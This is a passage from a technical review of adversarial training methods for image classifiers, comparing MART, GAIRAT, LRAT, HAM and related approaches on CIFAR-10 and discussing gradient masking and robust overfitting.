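Later tests were less favourable to MART. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, retrained all three methods and tested them with two attacks from AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. MART's accuracy under attack was 51.9%, the same as TRADES and about one point higher than plain adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was more than four points lower than that of plain adversarial training. With 500,000 added images from outside CIFAR-10, MART did slightly worse than plain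 adversarial training. They found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are a poor guide for weak attacks. One very large MART network kept 71.1% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD but only 60.6% against the stronger attacks.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Plain training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps | 52.7% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
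| Wang and colleagues, CW attack | 50.7% | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues, stronger attacks | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, stronger attacks, extra images | 58.4% | 59.5% | 58.3% |

The CW attack in the table maximises the gap between the scores of a wrong class and the correct one, instead of the cross-entropy.

Other AutoAttack results for MART vary widely. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% on CIFAR-100 for a retrained wide network. Altinisik and colleagues report 55.7% on CIFAR-10 for a trained network that Wang and colleagues published. AutoAttack should be a harder test than the CW attack, but Wang and colleagues found only 54.6% with CW on the same architecture, so the lower AutoAttack figures are more plausible.

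The original experiment with the two groups also relied on twenty-step PGD. Every error that PGD finds is real, so the drastic drop in robustness after leaving misclassified images unperturbed probably is too. The improvement from the added KL term is less certain, because a stronger attack might have reduced it. The network was also small, and a wide one would misclassify fewer training images, and perhaps different ones.

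### Unperturbed images are still training images

The experiment does not show what would happen if the misclassified images were removed. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing a few training examples did not reduce robustness, and they write that this is apparently untrue of misclassified examples. But their network still trained on all 6,500 images with their labels, only without perturbations, which is different from removing them. Lee and colleagues vary the number of hard examples in a simplified model and prove the opposite, that robust accuracy falls as that number rises.

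Wang and colleagues also kept the groups fixed, choosing them with a trained network and then retraining from the beginning. Clean images are easier to fit than perturbed ones, so the retrained network probably learned to classify many of the 6,500 images correctly, but training still never perturbed them. The drop in robustness may therefore come from leaving images unperturbed after the network learned them, and not only while it misclassified them.

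A comparison in the same paper by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. MMA, an earlier method, trains on the clean version of an image while the network misclassifies it and on a perturbed version once the network classifies it correctly. MMA reached 48.3% accuracy against twenty-step PGD, slightly more than the 47.6% of plain adversarial training, and the two were nearly equal under the CW attack. MMA also adapts the perturbation budget to each correctly classified image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving misclassified images unperturbed, but it suggests that doing so need not cause a large loss of robustness.

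The misclassified images are also likely to be more atypical, more ambiguous and more often mislabelled than the correctly classified ones, and they probably come disproportionately from difficult classes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being misclassified from the effect of being hard in general. A better comparison group would be images that the network only barely classifies correctly.

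### Reversing the attack on misclassified images

Altinisik and colleagues go further than leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They argue that the standard attack is harmful for these images because it pushes them further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. The network must then shift its boundary a long way to fit them, which worsens its predictions for nearby inputs.

In their linear example, the network predicts class +1 when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and class −1 otherwise. A point at (0.3, 0.4) has the label +1, but its coordinates sum to 0.7, so the network misclassifies it, and it is 0.3 short of the threshold. With a budget of 0.1 per coordinate, the standard attack moves the point to (0.2, 0.3), which is 0.5 short. Their method, A3T, moves it to (0.4, 0.5), which is only 0.1 short. They prove that, for linear models, the A3T point is never further from the boundary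 than the standard one.

A3T makes this change by running PGD against the class that the network predicts instead of the correct class:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

where ŷ is the network's prediction for the clean image. The network then trains on the perturbed image with its correct label. If the prediction is right, this is standard adversarial training. If it is wrong, the perturbation makes the wrong prediction less likely and, with two classes, makes the correct one more likely. With ten classes there is no such guarantee, because moving a cat image away from "dog" may move it towards "deer".

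With a wide network on CIFAR-10, A3T's best checkpoint reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 54.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, both nearly two points higher than plain adversarial training. MART with ordinary cross-entropy had higher robust accuracy, 56.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 84.2%. Under AutoAttack, A3T's robust accuracy was 52.1%.

A3T makes an image easier only while the network misclassifies it, and attacks it normally afterwards. Its result therefore supports the idea that the network needs to defend these images after learning them, and that how they are perturbed before then matters less. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the first experiment, that robustness depends on making the network withstand attacks on misclassified images, because making those images easier should then reduce robustness.

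Altinisik and colleagues say that attacks on misclassified images cause overfitting, by which they mean lower accuracy on new clean data. A3T still suffers from robust overfitting, and its robust accuracy falls by 2.2 points between the best and last checkpoints. They conclude that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of the drop.

### Five kinds of training image in fast adversarial training

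Fast adversarial training uses FGSM instead of PGD to save computation. Its main problem is catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness against PGD suddenly collapses during training. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied this collapse by sorting training images by the network's predictions on their clean and perturbed versions. Their five categories are the five combinations in the table for the cat image above.

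Gui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start, and the network collapsed at epoch 91. At that point, the attack changed the network's predictions on most misclassified images from wrong to correct, which they call label flipping. The attack was helping the network instead of producing difficult images. A3T deliberately produces a similar effect on misclassified images, but it still attacks the correctly classified ones. In the collapsed network, the attack had stopped working on those too.

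Gui and colleagues then ran an experiment similar to Wang and colleagues' first one. They perturbed only correctly classified images in one run, only misclassified images in another, and all images in a third. Perturbing only the misclassified images made training unstable and gave much lower robust accuracy than perturbing only the correctly classified ones. Perturbing all images gave the highest robust accuracy, although training was less stable than when only the correctly classified images were perturbed. Perturbing misclassified images therefore added some robustness in this setting too. The groups differed in size, so the runs do not show which kind of image contributes more per example.

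In a further test, they skipped perturbed images whose loss fell outside a chosen range during training and measured robustness with ten steps of PGD. With no limits, robust accuracy peaked at 43.3% and then fell to 1.2% by the end of training. Skipping images with a loss above 4.5 prevented this collapse, and the network ended at 43.7%, although only about 500 of 50,000 images were skipped. A loss that high means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1% or less.

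Skipping the easier half of the images worked even better. When the network trained only on the roughly 25,000 perturbed images with a loss of at least 1.5, robust accuracy ended at 50.8%, though clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 83.1% to 80.2%. So in fast adversarial training, most of the useful images seem to be fairly hard, but a very small number of extremely hard ones can trigger a collapse. Multi-step PGD training does not usually collapse in this way, so the benefit may be smaller there.

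### Images that matter for accuracy and images that matter for robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, reached a different conclusion about where to put extra training effort. They rank images by robustness confidence, a running average of the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the perturbed image:

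$$c_i^{t}=\alpha\,c_i^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(\hat x_i)$$

Here t indexes passes through the data, and α sets how much earlier passes count. They call the 30% of images with the lowest values, the hardest under attack, accuracy-crucial, and the 30% with the highest values, the easiest under attack, robustness-crucial. The hard group is more than twice as large as the misclassified group of Wang and colleagues, and it can include images that the network classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

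To find out what each group contributes, Ge and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. From pass 50, they changed the weights of the two loss terms for one group at a time. The normal weights were 1 for clean cross-entropy and 6 for KL.

Raising the clean weight on the hard images from 1 to 1.5 improved clean test accuracy considerably but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes on the easy images had little effect, probably because the network had already learned to classify them.

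Changing the KL weight had a different effect. Increasing it on the easy images raised robustness more, and lowered clean accuracy less, than increasing it on the hard ones. Reducing it on the hard images raised clean accuracy more, and lowered robustness less, than reducing it on the easy ones. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend a large KL weight for easy images and a small one for hard images. MART does the reverse, because its factor 1 − p gives hard images the larger weight.

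But they raised the KL weight from 6 to 18 on the easy images and only from 6 to 8 on the hard images, so that the results would change by similar amounts. A given increase in weight therefore had more effect on the hard images, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. The disagreement is about whether the gain in robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy, and the curves from the original two-group experiment show only robustness.

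The two experiments also differ in how much robust training they remove. Wang and colleagues removed all perturbations from the misclassified group throughout training, while Ge and colleagues reduced the KL weight on the hard group by a third, halfway through training. A network may need some robust training on hard images but gain more from additional robust training on easy ones.

The papers also disagree about robust overfitting. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MART lost 1.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, and TRADES lost 3.2. But Ge and colleagues list MART as making it worse than TRADES does. The training schedule may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues first cut the learning rate at pass 75, while Ge and colleagues cut it at pass 50 of 100, which leaves more time for robustness to decline.

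Ge and colleagues applied their recommendation by giving each image a KL weight that rises with its rank, from 1 for the hardest image to between 10 and 20 for the easiest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave TRADES higher robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at the same clean accuracy. Raising the weight for the easiest images also reduced robust overfitting.

They applied the same idea to single-step training by using larger attack steps for easy images and smaller ones for hard images. With GradAlign, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.4% to 40.6% under AutoAttack and from 76.0% to 76.5% on clean images. With FastAT, a simpler single-step method, varying the step size prevented catastrophic overfitting and raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 89.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.9% to 37.3%.

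## Putting more training effort into hard examples and hard classes

Several training methods give hard images a larger share of the loss, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues recommend. The best known is GAIRAT, or geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training. It raised the robust accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network by about six points under PGD, but its networks were less robust to other attacks than networks from plain adversarial training. Other methods try to raise robustness in a network's weakest classes, which contain many of the hard images.

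### The argument from limited capacity

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) begin their case for *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) with model capacity, meaning how much a network can fit. In ordinary training, a ResNet-18 easily fits all of CIFAR-10. But in adversarial training, they found that neither this network nor larger ones got close to zero error on the perturbed training images within 100 passes. Adding parameters reduced the error only modestly, and a slightly larger perturbation budget raised it significantly. With ε = 16/255, a ResNet-18 could hardly fit even the unperturbed images.

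They attribute this to the size of the region the network must fit. Ordinary training requires the right answer at one point per image, while adversarial training requires it everywhere within the budget, and the volume of that region grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. They argue that a network that cannot fit all these regions should fit the ones that affect where the decision boundary lies.

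Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call images near the decision boundary attackable and images far from it guarded. In plain adversarial training, the number of guarded images grows, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first falls. They argue that guarded images then dominate the weight updates, so training mostly reinforces what the network has already learned, and that this causes robust overfitting.

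Cross-entropy already gives more weight to images with a high loss. One argument for adding further weights in adversarial training is that a network trained on loss-maximising perturbations learns to avoid very high losses, so the loss separates important images from unimportant ones less well than it does in ordinary training.

The capacity argument depends partly on how long training lasts, since Dong and colleagues' wide network eventually fitted almost every training image under attack. Such a network is limited by its performance on new images, so a shortage of capacity can't explain why weighting would help.

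### How GAIRAT sets the weights

GAIRAT runs K steps of PGD on each image in a batch, counts the steps κ needed to flip the network's answer, and turns that count into a weight:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa(x,y)/K)\big)}{2}$$

The constant λ sets how many steps an image must survive before its weight drops. In the main experiment, K was 10 and λ was 0, so the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(2κ−10)). An image that flips after two steps has a weight of 0.998, one that flips after five has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. The hardest images count about 22,000 times as much as the easiest.

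GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so that reweighting does not change the overall size of the loss. The table shows this calculation for a batch of the four invented images from earlier, using their step counts at pass 150.

| | Frog | Cat like a dog | Ostrich | Ship labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps to flip, κ | 10 (survives) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
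| Weight before normalising | 0.00005 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Share of total weight, GAIRAT | 0.002% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Share of total weight, plain training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The frog has almost no effect on the update, and the mislabelled ship has the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention the option of discarding images far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but their method instead gives every misclassified image a large weight.

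The step count is not very informative early in training, because the network has not yet learned a sensible boundary. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which all examples have equal weight. For the wide network, this lasted 60 of the 120 passes through the data. A shorter burn-in or a lower λ made the network more robust to PGD but less accurate on clean examples. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, so GAIRAT becomes plain adversarial training.

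### Results in the original paper

The figures below are medians over five training runs of a wide network on CIFAR-10. PGD+ is a longer attack with five random starts of 40 steps each.

| Method and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, best | 86.9% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| GAIRAT, best | 85.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Plain training, last | 86.6% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
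| GAIRAT, last | 85.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% |

The gains are large, and clean accuracy falls by only about one point. The evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting is weaker. Between the best and last checkpoints, GAIRAT lost 4.1 points under 20-step PGD, compared with 5.2 for plain training. Under PGD+, it lost 5.3 points and plain training lost 5.2, so there was no reduction.

The paper's results also suggest that the robustness was specific to PGD. Under the CW attack, accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell to around 40% for both GAIRAT and plain training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and they acknowledge that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks.

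They report AutoAttack results only for networks trained with 500,000 extra images. With that data, a method reached 59.64% with GAIRAT's weights and 59.53% without them. Even this tiny gain is little evidence about the effect of emphasising hard images. The weighted version applies the weight w to the PGD-perturbed copy of an image and 1 − w to a copy perturbed by the CW attack. The two weights add up to 1, so easy images keep their full weight and only the type of attack changes.

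### An attack that rescales the outputs

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, used the published code to retrain GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 without the extra images. They then attacked the network with a modified PGD that multiplies the network's raw output scores by a constant before computing the loss. This changes the direction in which PGD searches but not the network's predictions.

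They tried constants from 0.01 to 100. Plain training did worst at 1, which is ordinary PGD, but GAIRAT did worst at 10.

| Attack | Plain training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD, 20 steps, scores multiplied by 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD+ | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD+, scores multiplied by 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

An attacker can choose the constant, so the methods should be compared by their lowest figures, which are 46.08% for plain training and 43.27% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT leads by seven points under ordinary PGD but trails by about three in this comparison. The size of the deficit is approximate because the unscaled figures come from the original paper, whereas Hitaj and colleagues ran the scaled attack on a publicly available plain network and their own GAIRAT network.

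Running PGD for more steps to see whether the attack has converged is a common check on robustness results, but it would not have revealed the problem. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 steps of a very fine-grained PGD barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

### How a reweighted loss can hide useful gradients

Hitaj and colleagues describe the effect as gradient masking, the same problem that Gowal and colleagues found in MART. The formula for the gradient suggests how reweighting could cause it. For an image x with correct class y, PGD follows

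$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where z_k is the raw score for class k and p_k is its probability. Each term is a direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, and its influence depends on that class's probability. If one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, PGD moves straight towards it. If the probability is spread over many classes, PGD follows an average of many directions, and this average may not lead to the nearest boundary.

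GAIRAT probably spreads predicted probability more evenly across the classes. When an image is still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD, its weight falls almost to zero, so training stops pushing the score for its correct class further above the other scores, whereas plain training keeps widening this gap for every image.

Suppose a network gives a cat image a score of 1.0 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. "Dog" is the closest rival, but it accounts for only 22% of the total weight in the sum above, and the eight irrelevant classes account for the other 78%. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the share for "dog" to 99.7%, so PGD moves almost directly towards "dog".

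This explanation also fits the results for plain training, where multiplying the scores by ten weakened the attack. Those networks have larger gaps between their scores, so multiplying the scores causes the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described. The CW attack compares the correct class directly with the highest-scoring wrong class, so spread-out probabilities do not affect it in the same way.

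### Local reweighting and tests with AutoAttack

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. It also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differ considerably from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. GAIRAT can therefore give nearly no weight to an image that looks safe under PGD, even though the CW attack still fools the network on it.

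When Gao and colleagues removed the mismatch between attacks by training GAIRAT with the CW attack, robustness against CW still fell in the same way. This suggests that the extreme weights themselves are part of the problem.

Their alternative, LRAT, perturbs each image with both PGD and CW and gives each perturbed copy its own weight:

$$w=2\sqrt{1-V}$$

For the PGD copy, V is the probability of the correct class. For the CW copy, V is the probability margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. If the two weights add up to less than 0.1, the unperturbed image gets the difference as its weight, so every image still contributes to training.

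Gao and colleagues call this local reweighting because it compares the copies of one image with each other, not with other images. Hard images still get more weight than easy ones. The weight is 0.63 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the PGD copy, and 1.90 when the probability is 0.1. These weights differ by a factor of three, compared with 22,000 between GAIRAT's extremes.

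The next table gives robust accuracy for three versions of each training method, all at the early checkpoint.

| Network, dataset and method | PGD: unweighted | PGD: GAIRAT | PGD: LRAT | AutoAttack: unweighted | AutoAttack: GAIRAT | AutoAttack: LRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, plain | 51.2% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 48.6% | 32.6% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, plain | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 47.8% | 38.7% | 47.7% |
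| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.3% | 60.9% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 35.3% | 48.2% |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.1% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 52.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% |

GAIRAT's weights raised accuracy under PGD by 5 to 8 points in every comparison but lowered it under AutoAttack by 9 to 16. LRAT raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points under PGD and 1 to 3 under CW, the two attacks it trains with, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was always within 0.2 points of the unweighted method's.

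Gao and colleagues also tested parts of LRAT on a ResNet-18. Compared with plain training, using only PGD copies and their weights raised accuracy by 1.5 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. This is the closest test of mild emphasis on hard images, because it adds neither a second attack nor a minimum weight. Using both attacks gave 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the minimum weight raised this to 48.6%, or to 48.9% when the extra weight went to the PGD copy instead of the clean image.

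The best version therefore beat plain training by 0.3 points. The minimum weight takes effect only when the network gives the correct class a probability above 99.7% on the PGD copy, which probably happens for few images in a network of this kind. So differences of less than a point may come partly from variation between training runs.

A more recent method focuses on the images that GAIRAT nearly ignores. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, argue that training on PGD examples often produces networks that resist PGD but do relatively poorly against other attacks. They add a regularization term that widens the gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the other classes. They apply it only to perturbed images that the network classifies correctly, because on misclassified images it could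 lower the correct class's probability further. They report better robustness against CW and AutoAttack, which fits the idea that the gap still needs widening on images that already withstand PGD.

### Why robust accuracy differs between classes

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 protects some classes much better than others, even though every class has the same number of training images. Researchers call this the robust fairness problem. In *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with standard adversarial training and measured an average robust accuracy of 43.4% under PGD, with 65.7% for the best class and 14.5% for the worst.

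Similarity between classes is one likely cause. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of a robust network, cats and dogs overlapped more than cats and ships. A small perturbation can push many cat images across the boundary into the dog class, and moving the boundary to protect them would make more dog images vulnerable. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) also observe in *FAIR-TAT* that adversarial training makes distinctive classes more robust, while classes that are hard to detect do worse.

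Hard images tend to come from hard classes. In a network that Lin and colleagues examined, the plane and car classes had the highest robust accuracy and the most images that withstood the first few attack steps, while the cat and deer classes had the lowest accuracy and the fewest such images. A method that favours hard images therefore shifts training towards cats and deer, even if it does not take class into account.

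Most earlier remedies work on whole classes. FRL (fair robust learning) adds a penalty when a class's natural or boundary error exceeds the average by more than a set threshold. It then raises the weight of that class or changes the size of its training perturbations. BAT (balance adversarial training) also considers which wrong classes the attacks lead to, since perturbed images of one class are often misclassified as a few particular others. CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training) chooses the perturbation size and other settings for each class and averages the network's weights over training.

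Such methods can improve results on a weak class but worsen them on strong ones. They also treat all images in a class alike, even though an easy cat image may need no extra training.

### HAM: dropping easy examples

Lin and colleagues instead select individual images. Their method, hard adversarial example mining or HAM, starts after 50 of 120 passes and handles each batch as follows:

1. It runs three steps of PGD on every image.
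2. It drops the images that the network still classifies correctly, but only for the current pass.
3. It runs the other seven steps on the remaining images.
4. It weights each of these by the largest change in the network's output scores between two successive attack steps, so images that a single step affects strongly count most.

Lin and colleagues avoid weighting images by the loss itself because hard images already have a high loss, and a larger weight would make the network more likely to overfit them.

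HAM's cut-off is stricter than GAIRAT's. An image that flips on the fourth step has a weight of 0.88 in GAIRAT and a weight of zero in HAM. Dropping images also saves time: a pass through CIFAR-10 took 78 seconds instead of 142. If an attack step takes about as long as a weight update, this saving implies that HAM drops around 60% of the images.

The figures below come from their tests on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, with error rates converted to accuracies.

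| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class | Gap between best and worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 43.4% | 14.5% | 51.2 points |
| FRL | 43.6% | 19.9% | 44.3 points |
| BAT | 50.2% | 24.1% | 50.8 points |
| CFA | 55.9% | 33.6% | 44.9 points |
| HAM | 52.0% | 35.8% | 30.9 points |

HAM more than doubled the accuracy of the worst class, but its gap between the best and worst classes is small partly because its best class is weaker. Adding the gap to the worst-class accuracy gives a best-class accuracy of 66.7% for HAM and 78.5% for CFA, while CFA's worst-class accuracy is only slightly lower than HAM's.

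On SVHN, HAM raised accuracy on the worst class from 34.1% to 53.0%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class rose only from 0% to 1%, and the gap grew from 73 to 75 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that 500 images per class may be too few for a method that discards some of them.

Part of HAM's gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from reducing robust overfitting. In another experiment in the HAM paper, plain training ended at 43.5% after 120 passes, close to the average in the table, which suggests that the table also describes networks at the end of training. Gao and colleagues got 51.2% from plain training on a similar network by using an early checkpoint. HAM's average of 52.0% is only 0.8 points higher, though stopping early might not help the worst class as much.

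Lin and colleagues attribute the overfitting to a conflict between easy and hard images. They found an average cosine similarity of −0.11 between the loss gradients of the two kinds of image. A negative value means an update for one kind tends to raise the loss on the other. But this conflict is symmetrical, so it does not show which kind to drop.

The HAM paper's reverse test also suggests that the choice of images matters mainly for the weak classes. Dropping the hard images instead of the easy ones gave an average robust accuracy of 47.1%, lower than HAM's 52.0% but higher than the 43.4% of plain training. Dropping either kind improved the average, but dropping hard images raised robust accuracy on the worst class only from 14.5% to 16.1%.

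The other controls do not show which of HAM's changes helps the worst class, because HAM appears to drop more images than any of them and also reweights the rest. Dropping the easiest 10% of images by confidence reduced the worst class's robust error from 85.8% to 82.8%, but dropping the easiest 30% left it at 85.2%, slightly worse than the 84.3% from dropping a random 30%. Randomly dropping up to 40% of images had little effect.

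HAM also improved the worst class when Lin and colleagues added it to other methods. With MART, worst-class accuracy rose from 24.5% to 49.0%, again under 20-step PGD. GAIRAT's large gains under that attack became large losses under AutoAttack, and HAM ignores easy images even more than GAIRAT does. Its gains for weak classes are therefore provisional until tests with stronger attacks confirm them.

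### FairAT: adding variety to hard examples

Fair adversarial training (FairAT) makes hard examples more diverse through data augmentation, which creates altered versions of training images. In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this added diversity narrows the robustness gap between classes. They identify hard examples by their high cross-entropy and argue that these examples give more detailed information about class differences than class averages do.

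FairAT improved average robustness by 2.13 points and worst-class robustness by 4.50 points with a wide network on CIFAR-10. Mou and colleagues also report better overall robustness and fairness than earlier methods on several datasets and under several attacks. FairAT's gains are much smaller than HAM's, but the networks differ, and HAM's comparison with plain training includes the effect of robust overfitting.

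Doubling the weight of a difficult cat image has the same effect on the loss as including the image twice, and the network may memorise it. Augmentation can instead produce two altered versions of the image, which show the network more of the range of cats it has to recognise. FairAT's gains may therefore come from the added variety rather than the emphasis on hard images. Applying the same augmentation to an equal number of easy images would help to separate the two effects.

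## Why robustness can fall as a model fits hard examples

Researchers disagree about what causes robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Liu and colleagues attribute it to hard images, which the network fits last. Dong and colleagues think that standard labels make the network too confident on perturbed images, and a third group blames images that the network already fits well. All three groups start from the observation that robust overfitting disappears or becomes much milder when the perturbation budget is small.

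### Training on only the easiest or only the hardest images

Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by d(x), their difficulty measure, which is based on average loss. (The 2024 journal version of their paper reverses the scale, so the hardest images score close to 1.) They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 images, taking the easiest 1,000, the hardest 1,000, or a random 1,000 from each class. They used ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and report the results as curves.

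The network trained on the easiest images did not overfit, and its robust test accuracy stayed level to the end. The network trained on random images showed the usual decline. The network trained on the hardest images had robust test accuracy close to chance. Training it for up to 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimiser did not help.

The pattern was the same on SVHN with subsets of 20,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the decline for random and hard images worsened as the budget rose from 2/255 to 6/255. With ordinary or single-step FGSM training, even the network trained on the hardest images reached reasonable test accuracy, and the difference between easy and hard subsets was much smaller.

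This experiment is confounded because Liu and colleagues tested every network on the whole test set, where most images are easier than the hardest fifth of the training set. A network trained only on hard images would probably do badly for that reason alone. The hardest images also include ambiguous and mislabelled ones. If many of the hardest cats look like dogs and vice versa, the network may learn the difference between the two classes partly backwards.

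The mismatch between training and test images is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network trained on easy images also faced a mismatch, and its robustness did not fall. Ordinary training on the hardest images involves a similar mismatch, but it did not fail. That comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the two hard subsets contain different images. Measuring robust accuracy separately on easy and hard test images would show how much of the failure comes from the mismatch.

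Even without the confound, images that are useless on their own might help a network that also trains on easier ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with the 10,000 easiest images and adding harder ones until they reached the full 50,000. The extra images improved robustness only if training stopped early. The harm therefore seems to depend on how closely the network fits the hard images, not simply on whether they are in the training set.

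### When the network fits each group

To see when this fitting happens, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 and divided the images into ten groups by difficulty. They tracked the average loss under attack for the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth and two groups in between.

Early in training, the loss of the easiest group fell much faster than the losses of the other groups. Late in training, the losses of the hardest and moderately hard groups fell fastest, while robust test error rose. Similarly, activations in the network's last hidden layer were large for easy images first, and those for hard images caught up later. Liu and colleagues take these activations as a sign of how strongly the network has extracted robust features from an image.

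The timing fits their explanation but does not establish the cause. The learning rate falls at passes 100 and 150, and a lower learning rate lets the network fit all its training images more precisely. By then the loss on easy images is already low and can't fall much further, so the hard images would show the largest drop whatever caused robustness to decline. The theory below is an attempt to explain why fitting hard images would make a classifier less robust.

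### Hard examples in a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights and x is the input. Suppose an attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The most damaging move is straight towards the decision boundary, which reduces y w·x by ε‖w‖, where y is the correct label and ‖w‖ is the length of w. This reduction is the same for every example, so the attack does not change which examples are closest to the boundary.

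Liu and colleagues use this to prove that adversarially trained logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Ordinary training converges to the same direction. The proof assumes that some linear classifier can separate the training examples even under attack. Only the nearest examples determine the direction, and they are also the hardest examples because they have the highest loss.

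To calculate the test error, Liu and colleagues assume that each example in group k has the form

$$x = y\,r_k\,\eta + z$$

Here η is a vector of length 1 that points from one class towards the other, and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the m dimensions. The number r_k is the average distance of group k from the ideal boundary. In a hard group r_k is small, so the noise hides more of the difference between the classes.

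The classifier trains on n examples from one group, l, and faces test examples from all K groups, where group k makes up a share p_k of the test data. If m is large enough compared with n log n, the robust test error is, with high probability,

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad g(r_l)=\sqrt{C_1-\frac{1}{C_2\,r_l^2+o(r_l^2)}}$$

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than a. The function g(r_l) is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and η, so it would be 1 if the two directions matched exactly. C₁ and C₂ are non-negative numbers that do not depend on ε or r_l, and o(r_l²) stands for terms that grow more slowly than r_l².

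Each term in the sum corresponds to one group of test examples. An example from group k lies r_k g(r_l) from the learned boundary on average, and the attack moves it ε closer. The classifier makes an error if the noise is larger than the remaining distance. Training on an easier group raises g, which lowers the error on every group, including the hard ones.

### A worked case with two groups

Suppose r is 4 for the hard group and 8 for the easy group, and each makes up half of the test data. Suppose also that g is 0.50 after training on hard examples and 0.75 after training on easy ones. The theory gives roughly these values for 100 training examples in 4,800 dimensions.

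With ε = 1, the classifier trained on hard examples has an error of Φ(4 × 0.50 − 1) = Φ(1), or 15.9%, on the hard group and Φ(8 × 0.50 − 1) = Φ(3), or 0.1%, on the easy group, for an average of 8.0%. The classifier trained on easy examples has errors of Φ(2), or 2.3%, and Φ(5), which is almost zero, for an average of 1.1%. With ε = 2, the average error is 26.1% for the classifier trained on hard examples and 7.9% for the one trained on easy examples, so the gap grows from 7 to 18 percentage points.

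Liu and colleagues state that this gap always grows with the budget, as long as the training data remain separable under attack, but larger budgets in the same example contradict this claim.

| Budget ε | Error after training on hard examples | Error after training on easy examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 7 points |
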